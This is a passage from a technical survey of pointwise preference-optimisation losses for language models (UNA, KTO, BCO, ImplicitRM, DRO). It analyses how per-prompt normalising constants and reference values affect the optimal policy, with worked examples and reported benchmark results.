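Subtracting the mean score is not enough either. *Improving Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) fits log-ratios by squared error to advantages, which measure how much better an action is than the reference model's average from the same point. Advantages therefore average zero under the reference model, but a proof in the paper's appendix shows that the log-ratios fall short of them by KL( π_ref ‖ π ) on average, so some error remains whenever training changes the policy.

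### Shifting the rewards in the two-response example

Adding the same number to both rewards doesn't change the optimal policy, but it changes the uncorrected match. The table shows the policy with the lowest squared error when β is 1 and the data contain both responses equally often. The last column shows progress on the RLHF objective, with the reference model at 0% and the optimal policy at 100%.

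| Rewards of A and B | Per-prompt constant | Optimal probability of A | Uncorrected match | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 9 | 9.620 | 0.731 | 0.52 | 19% |
| 2 and 1 | 1.620 | 0.731 | 0.60 | 66% |
| 1 and 0 | 0.620 | 0.731 | 0.66 | 89% |
| 0.380 and −0.620 | 0 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 100% |
| 0 and −1 | −0.380 | 0.731 | 0.79 | 92% |
| −2 and −3 | −2.380 | 0.731 | 0.97 | −80% |

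The match is exact only where the constant is zero. Rewards of 1 and 0 require probabilities that total 1.859, so both log-ratios must end up below their targets. Lowering a large probability by 10% reduces the total more than lowering a small one by 10%, so the fit with the least error lowers A's log-ratio more. It ends 0.73 below its target and B's ends 0.38 below, so the policy favours A less than it should. When the targets are too low, the fit raises A's log-ratio more than B's, and the policy favours A too much.

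A small offset does modest damage. With rewards of 1 and 0, the uncorrected match still achieves 89% of the possible gain. But whether an offset is small depends on β. At the β of 0.03 that Wang, Bi and colleagues used for their offline score runs, rewards of 10 and 9 in this table correspond to scores of only 0.30 and 0.27. Most scores on a scale from 0 to 1 would correspond to even larger rewards.

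### How the data change the answer

The fit in the first row is close to 0.5 because A makes up half of the data. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, explain this dependence. Their loss subtracts a value V(x) from each score before matching it, and they work out what happens if V(x) is fixed at a wrong number. Fixing it at zero gives the uncorrected match, for which the best policy satisfies

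r(x,y) − r̂(x,y) = κ π(y|x)/μ(y|x).

Here μ(y|x) is the response's share of the prompt's data, and κ is the average gap between score and implicit reward over those data. If every target is reachable, κ is zero and the shares do not matter, because every error is zero regardless of its weight. Otherwise, reducing the error on some responses increases it on others, and minimizing the loss allows larger errors on responses that seldom appear.

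With rewards of 1 and 0, the fitted probability of A is 0.74 if A makes up three quarters of the data and 0.59 if it makes up one quarter. With rewards of 10 and 9 and A at one quarter of the data, the fitted probability is 0.29, so training would make A, the higher-scoring response, less likely than it was under the reference model. When all targets are far too high, the policy roughly matches the mix of responses in the data.

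Richemond and colleagues also bound the error. At worst, the log-probability of a response differs from its optimal value by

(2/β) max | ( V^π(x) − V(x) ) ( 1 − π(y|x)/μ(y|x) ) |,

where V^π(x) is the value that would best fit the trained policy and the maximum runs over responses. With rewards of 1 and 0, equal data shares and V(x) = 0, the bound is 0.35 and the largest actual error is 0.24. The bound shrinks to zero if V(x) is right, or if the data follow the trained policy's own probabilities. The second case is why the missing constant does no harm to the average update in on-policy training.

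These results assume that the data cover all the responses the reference model can write. Real datasets contain one or two long responses per prompt, so the requirement that probabilities sum to one rarely limits the fit. If a response has a reference log-probability of −200 and a score of 0.9, again with β at 0.03, matching the score requires a log-probability of −170. The policy can easily reach that by moving a tiny amount of probability from responses outside the dataset. If two such responses have different scores, the policy can match both, and the gap between their implicit rewards will be correct.

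The error is then in the level of the log-ratio. Suppose the per-prompt constant is 0.93. The correct log-ratio for this response is −1, so the model should write it only about 37% as often as before, but the uncorrected loss pushes its probability towards about 10¹³ times its earlier value. This training raises the probability of nearly every response in the dataset, good or mediocre, and lowers the total probability of the responses outside it. Only the scored responses enter the loss, so which other responses lose probability depends on how the network generalises. With short answers, such as labels or multiple-choice letters, a dataset can cover most of the reference model's probability, and the distortions in the table apply directly.

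### What reward equivalence supports

The best argument for UNA's position comes from the DPO paper. Rafailov and colleagues prove that subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward gives an equivalent reward that is exactly a log-ratio, provided the reference model gives every response nonzero probability.

They also prove that this version is unique. Suppose two rewards differ by f(x), and one is the log-ratio for a policy π and the other is the log-ratio for a policy π′. Then π′(y|x) = π(y|x) exp(f(x)/β). Summing over responses gives 1 = exp(f(x)/β), so f(x) is zero. Each set of equivalent rewards therefore has exactly one member for which λ = 1 is correct. Finding that member from raw scores requires computing the constant that UNA was designed to avoid.

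Wang, Bi and colleagues object to the idea of equivalence, writing that the DPO paper offers no rigorous proof of it and shows only that the two rewards induce the same optimal policy. But equivalence is a definition, which needs no proof, and the DPO paper proves its consequences for both preferences and the optimal policy. Wang, Bi and colleagues are right that equivalent rewards are still different numbers. This doesn't affect DPO, which uses only gaps between rewards, but it matters a great deal for a loss that compares a log-ratio with a single score.

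A second argument for UNA does not depend on λ. If the data come from the reference model and the scores average zero or more, the policy that minimises the uncorrected loss cannot do worse on the RLHF objective than the reference model. In this case, μ in the formula above is π_ref, and κ equals the average score plus β KL( π_ref ‖ π ), so κ is at least the average score. The reference model's value on the objective is the average score. The policy's value is κ multiplied by the average of π/π_ref over its own responses, which is never below 1. *Improving Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models* applies this reasoning to advantages.

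The guarantee is weaker than optimality, since 19% of the possible improvement would satisfy it. It also fails when scores are too low, as the last row of the table shows. It doesn't cover datasets such as HelpSteer2, whose responses come from other models.

### How close a rescaled score can come

A developer who cannot compute β log Z(x) may still be able to approximate it. When β is large compared with the spread of the rewards, expanding the exponential gives

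β log Z(x) ≈ mean reward + variance/(2β),

with both taken over the reference model's responses. As β shrinks, the highest rewards dominate the average, and the constant tends to the maximum reward. For the two-response example with rewards of 1 and 0:

| β | Exact constant | Mean + variance/(2β) | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.512 | 0.513 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.620 | 0.625 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.931 | 1.750 | 1 |
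| 0.03 | 0.979 | 4.667 | 1 |

At β = 1, the large-β formula is off by less than 1%. At β = 0.1, it gives 1.75, which is impossible because the constant cannot exceed the maximum reward.

Subtracting the mean reward, as some RLHF work has done to reduce variance, is therefore a reasonable correction at large β. UNA's experiments use both a small β (0.03, in the offline score runs) and a large one (30, in the revised online runs). The online runs need the correction least, because they sample from the current policy. For the offline runs, it would be better to subtract the top of the scale, so that scores run from −1 to 0. UNA's offline scores run from 0 to 1, which leaves nearly the whole constant in the target if the reference model sometimes writes an excellent answer.

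The small-β rule, which sets the constant to the maximum reward, is less accurate when the reference model rarely reaches that maximum. A closer approximation is the maximum reward plus β log p, where p is the probability that the reference model reaches it. Suppose a programming problem gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and β is 0.03. The constant is 0.997 if the model solves the problem nine times in ten, 0.931 if it solves it one time in ten, and only 0.586 if it solves it once in a million tries. In the last case, subtracting 1 from every score would set the target for a correct solution to 0 instead of 0.414. The correct target corresponds to a log-ratio of almost 14, so the loss would fail to reinforce the rare solutions from which the model has most to learn.

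No single shift solves all of these problems. Richemond and colleagues note that one constant for the whole dataset recovers the optimal policy if the correct value is the same for every prompt. Normalising the scores separately for each prompt comes closer, but it requires several responses per prompt, and people use pointwise methods largely because they have only one.

Shifting scores downwards is also risky. With scores from −1 to 0, the loss initially lowers the probability of every response scored below 0, without specifying where that probability should go. Rafailov and colleagues saw an extreme form of this with unlikelihood training, a baseline that raises the preferred response's probability and lowers the other's without limit. On summarisation prompts, its model repeated the word "when" many times. UNA's squared error has finite targets, so it should be less prone to such a collapse,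 but a score of −1 at a β of 0.03 still sets a target log-ratio of −33. Targets that are too high make the model imitate the dataset, which is a milder problem and may even help if the dataset's answers are better than the model's own. This could be one reason scores from 0 to 1 work tolerably well despite the theory.

### How surveys describe the result

The log-ratio is the optimal reward if "reward" means the correctly shifted version, but generally not if it means the score a response received. Later descriptions of UNA tend to lose this distinction. In a survey with the same lead author as UNA, Wang, Ramnath and colleagues repeat the proof and write that the log-sum inequality eliminates the partition function. Just before this, they describe the method of Richemond and colleagues, which starts from the same objective but keeps a term V(x) = β log Z(x). The two equations give different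 rewards for the same policy unless Z(x) is 1, but the survey does not discuss the difference.

In *UFT*, Wang, Bi and colleagues refer to an "alternative proof" and a "novel mapping" between reward and policy. Wang is more careful in *GIFT*, calling the log-ratio a "special" optimal reward, but does not say which scores qualify. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, by a different group, describes UNA as a move from maximising reward to calibration, in which the log-ratio should approximately equal the feedback signal. This describes the loss fairly, but as an account of the optimal policy it leaves out the constant, and a reader could easily conclude that perfect calibration to a score between 0 and 1 is possible and desirable.

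### Whether the gap matters in practice

UNA's score-trained models improved on their starting points, so a wrong constant does not rule out good results. A better test would hold the data and tuning fixed and change only whether the loss depends on absolute levels. The closest comparison comes from LiPO, a method that trains on several scored responses to each prompt. According to Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, its developers compared seven losses built on the same log-ratio. The five that compare responses, and so cancel the constant, all did better than the two pointwise losses, and pointwise squared error did worst.

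This result fits the theory but does not isolate the constant's effect. Comparative losses differ from pointwise ones in other ways, such as how they weight close comparisons and how sensitive they are to the scale of the scores. To separate these effects, an experiment would have to keep the squared error and vary only the number subtracted from each prompt's scores.

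## Learning from approval and disapproval labels

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is the simplest kind of pointwise feedback. The methods that train on such labels compare each response's implicit reward r̂ with a reference value δ shared by all prompts, then push approved responses above it and rejected responses below it. Suppose a rater approves a response with probability σ(r(x,y)), where r is some explicit reward. The optimal policy's implicit reward is r − β log Z(x), so σ(r̂ − δ) equals the approval rate only if δ = −β log Z(x). This constant differs between prompts, so a shared δ can only approximate it.

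In 2023, ULMA (unified language model alignment) was an early pointwise version of DPO. It accepts binary or continuous labels and learns from human demonstrations in the same step. The best-known methods for binary labels, KTO and BCO, date from 2024.

### The KTO loss

KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took its form from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes. According to this theory, people see an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point, become less sensitive further away from it, and feel losses more strongly than equal gains. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the theory's original curve, which made training numerically unstable, with the logistic function. An approved response contributes the first of these losses and a rejected response the second:

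λ_D ( 1 − σ( r̂(x,y) − z₀ ) ) and λ_U ( 1 − σ( z₀ − r̂(x,y) ) ).

Here z₀ is the reference point, and λ_D and λ_U are the weights for desirable and undesirable responses, both 1 by default. If one label is rarer, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend raising its weight until the approvals' total weight is 1 to 1.5 times that of the rejections. With ten rejections for every approval and λ_U at 1, this puts λ_D between 10 and 15.

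The gradient for an approved response is

−λ_D β σ(u) ( 1 − σ(u) ) ∇log π(y|x), where u = r̂(x,y) − z₀,

and for a rejected response the sign flips and λ_U replaces λ_D. The factor σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) is 0.25 when u is 0 and only 0.018 when u is 4 or −4. KTO therefore learns little from a response that is already far on the correct side of the reference point, and equally little from one that is far on the wrong side. Ethayarajh and colleagues see the second property as protection against wrong labels. They acknowledge that it can also make training ignore examples that are correct but hard, and suggest a smaller β and more passes over the data in that case.

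### Estimating the reference point

In the theoretical version of KTO, z₀ is β KL( π ‖ π_ref ) for the given prompt, which is the average implicit reward of the policy's own responses. Subtracting z₀ from r̂ would remove the per-prompt constant, because at the optimal policy every implicit reward contains the same constant, and so does their average. In the two-response example with rewards of 1 and 0, z₀ is 0.111 and the differences are 0.269 and −0.731, which equal the explicit rewards minus the policy's average reward of 0.731.

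Computing this value would require sampling from the policy for every prompt, which is slow. KTO instead pairs each prompt in a small batch with the response to the next prompt, averages the implicit rewards of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative result with zero. The whole batch shares this estimate, which is held fixed when computing gradients so that training cannot lower the loss by moving the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues avoid the correctly matched responses because people often chose those as especially good or bad examples, with unusually large log-ratios.

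Because the estimate uses responses mismatched with their prompts, it provides little information about how hard a prompt is, but it does detect general drift. If training makes all text of the kind in the dataset more likely, the mismatched responses also become more likely, and the loss on approved responses does not improve. To reduce that loss, the policy has to make good answers more likely specifically on the prompts they belong to.

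Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, used an even simpler estimate, setting the reference point to the average implicit reward of the batch's own responses. This avoids the extra work of mismatched pairs. Diffusion language models refine a whole text in parallel instead of writing it token by token, so the exact probability of a response takes too much computation and training uses an approximation. With an AI judge, the trained model's adjusted win rate against the original model was 65.9% on one dataset and 62.3% on another. A fairly crude shared reference point can therefore still allow useful training, though these results do not show how the method compares with DPO.

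### Cross-entropy and the DPO loss

BCO (binary classifier optimization) treats the policy as a classifier that predicts approval. In *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) use the standard cross-entropy loss, which is −log σ( r̂ − δ ) for an approved response and −log σ( δ − r̂ ) for a rejected one. They justify this loss by proving that the sum of the two terms is always greater than the DPO loss on the same pair.

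The proof is short. Let a be the implicit reward of the approved response and b that of the rejected one, with δ at zero for now. Since −log σ(z) = log( 1 + e^(−z) ), the two cross-entropy terms add up to

log( (1 + e^(−a)) (1 + e^b) ) = log( 1 + e^(b−a) + e^(−a) + e^b ).

The DPO loss is log(1 + e^(b−a)), which lacks the last two terms. Both are positive, so the cross-entropy is larger. Subtracting δ from both rewards leaves their difference unchanged, and the inequality still holds.

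The shift δ makes the bound tighter. The extra terms become e^(−(a−δ)) and e^(b−δ). Their product does not depend on δ, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, at δ = (a + b)/2, the midpoint of the two implicit rewards. If a = 5 and b = 3, the DPO loss is 0.13, while cross-entropy is 3.06 without a shift and 0.63 with δ = 4. Without the shift, most of the loss comes from the rejected response's high implicit reward, even though the chosen response's is higher.

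Unpaired labels don't provide a midpoint for each pair, so Jung and colleagues average the implicit rewards of all approved responses and all rejected responses separately, take the midpoint of the two averages, and smooth it over training steps. The theorem's best shift differs from pair to pair, but BCO uses one shift for the whole dataset. The bound also doesn't guarantee that the policy with the lowest cross-entropy has the lowest DPO loss.

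### A response that 70% of raters approve

Suppose many raters judge the same response and 70% approve it. With u as the distance between the implicit reward and the reference value, the average cross-entropy is

−0.7 log σ(u) − 0.3 log( 1 − σ(u) ).

The derivative of the loss with respect to u is σ(u) − 0.7, so the loss is lowest where σ(u) = 0.7. There, u equals the log-odds of approval, log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. Training makes the response more likely when u is below this value and less likely when u is above it.

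The average KTO loss, with both weights at 1, is

0.7 ( 1 − σ(u) ) + 0.3 σ(u) = 0.7 − 0.4 σ(u).

The expected KTO loss keeps falling as u rises, so KTO has no finite target. The upward push on u fades as the logistic function flattens, reaching a tenth of its initial strength at u = 3.6. There is no finite target because the KTO loss is the absolute error between σ(u) and a label of 1 or 0. The median label minimises absolute error, and it is 1 whenever most raters approve. Cross-entropy and squared error are minimised by the mean label, which is 0.7.

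If KTO gives approvals and disapprovals equal weight, it pushes a response with 51% approval upwards, as it does one with 99%, but 49 times more weakly. With weights of λ_D for approvals and λ_U for disapprovals, it pushes a response upwards only if its approval rate is above λ_U/(λ_D + λ_U). Tversky and Kahneman found in experiments with gambles that losses typically weigh 2.25 times as much as gains. If λ_U were 2.25 times λ_D, KTO would push a response upwards only if more than 69% of raters approved it.

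Ethayarajh and colleagues consider it an advantage that KTO favours the majority's choice. If 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the DPO loss is lowest when A's implicit reward exceeds B's by 0.85. At β = 0.1, this gap multiplies A's odds relative to B by about 4,800, so the optimal DPO policy still favours B if the reference model favours B by more than that. A KTO update always raises A relative to B. But the KL penalty is meant to keep the policy near the reference model when the evidence for moving is modest, so with 70% agreement it is arguably correct for the policy to still favour B.

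In practice, most responses receive only one label. Cross-entropy has no finite target for an individual response in that case either, because a single approval counts as 100%. A target such as 0.85 is possible only if the network averages labels across similar responses. The target also depends on the balance of the dataset, because BCO averages over approved and rejected responses separately. With three approvals for every rejection, the target for 70% approval drops from 0.85 to −0.25.

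Cross-entropy also accepts fractional labels. A score s between 0 and 1 gives the loss

−s log σ( r̂ − δ ) − (1 − s) log( 1 − σ( r̂ − δ ) ),

which is lowest at log( s/(1 − s) ) above the reference value, the same target that the logistic form of UNA's loss sets relative to zero. For KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest splitting scores at a threshold and giving extreme scores more weight, but they leave a loss designed for scores to future work.

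### One reference value for easy and hard prompts

Using the same reference value for every prompt can reverse the order of the targets. Suppose β is 1 and raters approve 90% of the time whichever answer the reference model gives to an easy prompt. On a hard prompt, 99 in 100 of its answers get 10% approval and the remaining one gets 50%. The correct implicit reward is 0 for the easy prompt's answers, since all are equally good, and 2.1 for the hard prompt's best answer. Cross-entropy with a shared reference value of 0 sets these targets to 2.2 and 0. Changing the shared value moves both targets by the same amount, so it can't correct their order.

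BCO has a second component that reduces this problem. Jung and colleagues' proof assumes that approvals and rejections come from the same prompts, but they point out that a model that writes well and codes badly will collect approvals mostly on writing prompts and rejections mostly on coding prompts. They train a small classifier to estimate, from the prompt alone, the probability q that its label is an approval, and then weight each rejected response by q/(1 − q).

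Jung and colleagues present this as a way to match the two sets of prompts, but it also roughly corrects the target for each prompt. If approvals and rejections are equally common overall, the weight subtracts log( q/(1 − q) ) from the target. In the example, the targets become 0 and about 2.2, close to the correct values. The correction is less accurate at the β of 0.1 that both KTO and BCO normally use. The hard prompt's constant then depends mostly on its rare good answer, whose correct implicit reward is only 0.46. The correction also requires a classifier that can predict from a prompt's text how well the model usually answers it. Richemond and colleagues instead learn a separate value for each prompt, and report better results than KTO.

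Jung and colleagues deliberately created this kind of imbalance in one experiment. They took approved responses mainly from ShareGPT conversation prompts and rejected responses mainly from FLAN language-task prompts. When only a quarter of the training data came from prompts with both labels, KTO and unweighted BCO made a small model worse on the FLAN tasks than it was before training, while weighted BCO improved it.

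### Comparisons with DPO in 2024

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO by splitting each preference pair into an approved and a rejected response. The table shows results for an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B after one training pass over UltraFeedback. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and TydiQA contains questions in several languages.

| Method | GSM8K | BBH | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
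|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 37.7 | 11.6 |
| KTO with z₀ = 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 12.1 |
| KTO with cross-entropy | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 7.4 |

KTO scores 13.5 points higher than DPO on GSM8K but lower on TydiQA. Fixing the reference point at zero lowers KTO's GSM8K score by 4 points, while switching to cross-entropy lowers it by 11, so the shape of the loss matters more here than the reference point. DPO barely changed the starting model's scores on three of the four tests, so a stronger DPO run might have narrowed the gap. However, Ethayarajh and colleagues used DPO's usual learning rate for both methods, although they found that KTO works best at a rate 2 to 10 times higher.

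Human raters also compared model answers with human-written ones from the OpenAssistant dataset. They preferred the KTO model's answer 72.9% of the time and the DPO model's 62.1%, with 214 comparisons for each. This difference was statistically significant, but the difference with GPT-4 as the judge (65.2% versus 60.0%) was not.

KTO also needs few approved examples. With Llama 7B, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the approved responses, raised λ_D to 13.33, and still did better than DPO on the full data. But all these labels came from comparisons, which makes a shared reference value look better than it would with real feedback. Splitting a pair marks one response good and the other bad, however hard the prompt, so each prompt starts with an approval rate of 50%. Even if training keeps only one of the two responses, its label still depends on how it compared with the other.

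Jung and colleagues tested both kinds of label. They trained Mistral 7B and the 1.6-billion-parameter StableLM 2 on two datasets of preference pairs. Cross-entropy with the shift beat DPO in two of the four model-dataset combinations, and without the shift it did worse than DPO. On one of the datasets, a collection of comparisons from Anthropic, KTO's improvement was only about half of DPO's.

For more realistic labels, they built three datasets from UltraFeedback, each containing one model's responses, and counted a helpfulness score of 5 as approval and anything lower as rejection. KTO failed to improve StableLM on two of the three. On the third, which contained GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses, the trained StableLM model won 12.2% of comparisons with GPT-3.5 Turbo after plain cross-entropy, 13.8% with the shift, 14.8% with the prompt weights and 16.2% with both. These gains are small, but all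 are in the direction the theory predicts.

The two papers disagree about whether KTO or cross-entropy is better, and neither comparison is quite fair to the losing method. Jung and colleagues trained every method at a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁶, a fifth of the rate Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested cross-entropy with KTO's reference point, which cannot fall below zero, whereas BCO's midpoint can. This difference matters if training lowers the implicit rewards of both approved and rejected responses.

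### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Later results do not show a general advantage for either binary labels or pairs. The published version of the BCO paper, *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), reports that BCO performs on par with DPO on paired data. It adds tests on five-point ratings of responses to real users' queries. UNA's binary version, which subtracts no reference value, did not consistently outperform KTO.

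*Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) compares DPO and KTO on code, using the same pool of candidate programs for both. DPO trained on pairs of a passing and a failing program, and KTO trained on individually labelled programs. KTO was ahead on five of the seven reported scores and DPO on the other two, with no difference larger than 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. KTO has the practical advantage that it can also use problems where every candidate passes or every candidate fails, which yield no pairs for DPO.

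*Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025) reports that DPO failed when used to train models to call software tools. The good and bad responses in each pair were often identical except for one parameter value. DPO's gradient subtracts one response's gradient from the other's, so most of it cancels when the responses are nearly identical. KTO may have the same problem, because if both responses are in the same batch with equal weights, its upward and downward pushes on the shared text also largely cancel.

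Binary methods do worse when the rejections are unreliable. In *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) adapted a model to individual users by treating each user's past writing as approved and other people's as rejected. They used ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, to measure how closely the model's text matched what the user had written.

| Method | Abstracts | Reviews | Headlines |
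|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the user's writing | 0.378 | 0.319 | 0.203 |
| KTO | 0.370 | 0.298 | 0.191 |
| BCO | 0.373 | 0.315 | 0.197 |
| DPO-based method (CoPE) | 0.392 | 0.335 | 0.205 |
| Corrected binary method | 0.398 | 0.353 | 0.215 |

KTO and BCO both scored below plain imitation. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the fact that other people's reviews are mostly competent, so penalizing them also penalizes what they share with the user's reviews. They correct for this by estimating how much of the rejected text is acceptable and subtracting that share from the rejection loss. The comparison with the DPO-based method is less direct, because that method takes its rejected examples from the model's own output.

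They also found that the reference value can drift towards whichever label dominates a batch. Keeping a separate running average for each label and taking the midpoint prevents this. Without that step, even the corrected method did worse than imitation when the user's history was short and rejections outnumbered approvals by 1.5 to 1.

### When users choose whether to click

Users of a chat product rate only some of the answers they receive. Suppose 70% of users are satisfied with an answer, but 2% of the satisfied users click thumbs-up while 10% of the dissatisfied ones click thumbs-down. Approvals then make up only 32% of the labels. The cross-entropy target falls from 0.85 to −0.76, and KTO with equal weights lowers the answer's probability instead of raising it. If these click rates were the same for all prompts, counting each approval five times would correct the error. But users may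 often report code that fails and rarely rate a dull poem, in which case the right correction differs between prompts.

User actions such as copying an answer are far more common than ratings, but they don't clearly show which answers users reject. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* that people often copy a good factual answer but seldom copy a good reply in casual conversation. Training that treats every uncopied answer as rejected therefore counts many good conversational replies as bad.

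ImplicitRM trains two models. The reward model estimates the probability that the user is satisfied, and the second estimates the probability that a satisfied user would act, for example by copying the answer. A copied answer counts as approved. An uncopied answer gets a fractional label, computed by Bayes' rule from the two current estimates. If the estimated probability of satisfaction is 0.8, an uncopied answer gets a label of 0.79 if satisfied users copy 5% of the time and 0.29 if they copy 90% of the time. Both models then train on these labels with cross-entropy, and the process repeats.

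Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are correct. This condition is hard to meet because the data directly show only the product of the probability that an answer satisfies a user and the probability that a satisfied user copies it. For example, a 4% copying rate could mean that 80% of users were satisfied and 5% of those copied the answer, or that 5% were satisfied and 80% of those copied it. The method also assumes that every copy signals approval, though people sometimes copy an answer to complain about it.

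The experiments simulated user actions on three datasets with known labels. On UltraFeedback, a naive reward model, which treated uncopied answers as rejected, explained 15% of the variance in the true labels, compared with 48% for the best competing method and 52% for ImplicitRM. ImplicitRM's lead over the naive model shrank as a larger share of satisfied users acted. Wang, Yang and colleagues then trained reward models on simulated safety feedback and used them for online reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.838 on HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests, when trained with the naive reward model and 0.926 when trained with ImplicitRM.

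## Learning a separate value for each prompt

Easy and hard prompts need different reference values. Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), a 2024 method from Google DeepMind, trains a second neural network to supply them. This network takes the prompt as input and outputs a number V(x), which should converge to the per-prompt constant β log Z(x). Richemond and colleagues call V a value function, the reinforcement learning term for a policy's expected total reward from a given starting point. The name fits because β log Z(x) is also the maximum of the RLHF objective on that prompt.

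### The loss and its unique optimum

DRO's loss for one scored response is

L = ½ ( r(x,y) − V(x) − r̂(x,y) )².

The optimal policy and V = β log Z bring this to zero on every response. Richemond and colleagues prove that no other pair does so, provided the data cover exactly the responses that the reference model can write. Suppose some policy π and value V also reach zero loss. Then r − V equals β log(π/π_ref) for every response, which rearranges to

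π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x,y)/β ) / exp( V(x)/β ).

Because the probabilities must sum to one, exp(V/β) must equal Z(x), as λ did in UNA's proof, so π is the optimal policy. Training can therefore adjust the two networks separately, without a rule linking them.

The proof needs the coverage condition because it sums over all responses. If the data in the two-response example, with rewards of 1 and 0 and β at 1, contain only response A, zero loss requires only that V = 1 − log( 2π(A|x) ). The correct pair, a probability of 0.731 and a value of 0.620, satisfies this equation, but so do a probability of 0.5 with a value of 1 and a probability of 0.303 with a value of 1.5. No real dataset covers every response a language model can write, so the theorem describes an ideal case.

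### Two gradients from one error

Write e for the error r − V − r̂ on one response. The gradients are

∇L = −e ∇V(x) for the value network and
∇L = −β e ∇log π(y|x) for the policy.

When a response scores higher than V + r̂, training raises both the prompt's value and the response's probability. Richemond and colleagues divide the policy's gradient by β, since a small β would otherwise slow the policy's learning relative to the value network's. Their printed algorithm also drops β from the part of the gradient that keeps the policy near the reference model. This makes no difference at β = 1, their main setting, but the algorithm needs that factor restored for any other β.

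For a fixed policy, the best V is the average of r − r̂ over the prompt's data. At the first step, this is the average score. DRO therefore begins by making above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely, whereas UNA's plain loss makes every response with a positive score more likely.

With offline data, V does more than reduce noise, because it changes the average update. In the two-response example, suppose the policy still gives each response a probability of 0.5, and consider the first average push on the log-odds of response A:

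| Share of A in the data | Push for any V | Push with V = 0 | Push with V at the average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.125 + 0.25V | 0.125 | 0.1875 |
| 1/2 (as in the policy) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3/4 | 0.375 − 0.25V | 0.375 | 0.1875 |

Without V, the push towards A is three times as strong when A is common in the data as when it is rare, even though A's advantage over B is the same in both cases. Setting V to the average score makes the two pushes equal.

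DRO also replaces the usual KL penalty with a penalty on the squared log-ratio, computed on the responses in the dataset. The two penalties' gradients match only when those responses come from the current policy.

### What an error in V costs

Richemond and colleagues' bound on the policy's error was 0.35 for the two-response example with V fixed at zero. The bound applies to any wrong V, so a policy trained with a nearly correct V is nearly optimal. If V is 0.1 too low in the example and the data contain both responses equally often, the trained policy gives A a probability of 0.717 instead of 0.731.

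When responses are long and each prompt has few of them, the policy can match whatever target V gives, so any error in V passes directly into the log-ratio. The error multiplies the target probability of every response to the prompt by exp(error/β). An error of 0.1 changes these probabilities by about 10% if β is 1 but by a factor of 28 if β is 0.03, so a smaller β requires a more accurate value network.

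### One response per prompt

DRO's main selling point is that it needs only one response per prompt, but its loss is also weakest in that setting. Suppose every prompt appears once and V can take any value for each prompt. Then setting V(x) = r(x,y) − r̂(x,y) brings the loss to zero for any policy, including the reference model itself or a model that has learned to avoid good answers.

The policy and the value network V are trained to reduce the same error, so the result depends on how quickly each does so. If V memorises the scores, the policy has nothing left to learn from. DRO can learn from single responses only if V has to generalise across prompts.

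Suppose two similar prompts have responses with scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and the value network outputs 0.6 for both. Training then makes the first response more likely and the second less likely. This is right if the reference model does equally well on both prompts. But if the second prompt is harder, a score of 0.4 may be unusually good for it, in which case training should make that response more likely. The value network therefore has to be flexible enough to capture differences in difficulty but not so flexible that it fits individual scores. The same trade-off applies to BCO's prompt classifier. Predicting each prompt's value with a network trained only on other prompts could reduce this overfitting, but DRO does not do this.

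Several responses to the same prompt make the method less dependent on generalisation. With two, even an unrestricted V can do no better than the average of r − r̂, which leaves a loss proportional to

( (r₁ − r₂) − (r̂₁ − r̂₂) )².

The policy then has to match the gap between the two scores, and the constant cancels as it does in DPO. With four responses, there are three independent gaps to match. The data still do not determine the overall level of the implicit rewards, because raising all of a prompt's implicit rewards and lowering V by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged.

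Richemond and colleagues also describe DRO-P, a version without a value network. In theory, it would minimise the variance of r − r̂ across responses to the same prompt, but this variance can't be estimated from a single response. DRO-P instead uses the variance across a batch of different prompts, which amounts to giving the whole batch one shared value. They report that DRO-P improved on the starting model but performed worse than DRO-V, the version with a value network.

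### Experiments with T5

Richemond and colleagues trained two T5 models, with 770 million and 3 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback. Both had already been trained to follow instructions. T5, an older model family, encodes the prompt with one network and writes the response with another. PaLM 2, a Google model, judged pairs of answers to 5,000 test prompts. Each percentage is the share of comparisons that the first-named model won.

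| Comparison | 770M | 3B |
|---|---|---|
| DRO-V against starting model | 78.9% | 81.5% |
| KTO against starting model | 67.5% | 78.2% |
| DRO-V against KTO | 63.4% | 57.5% |

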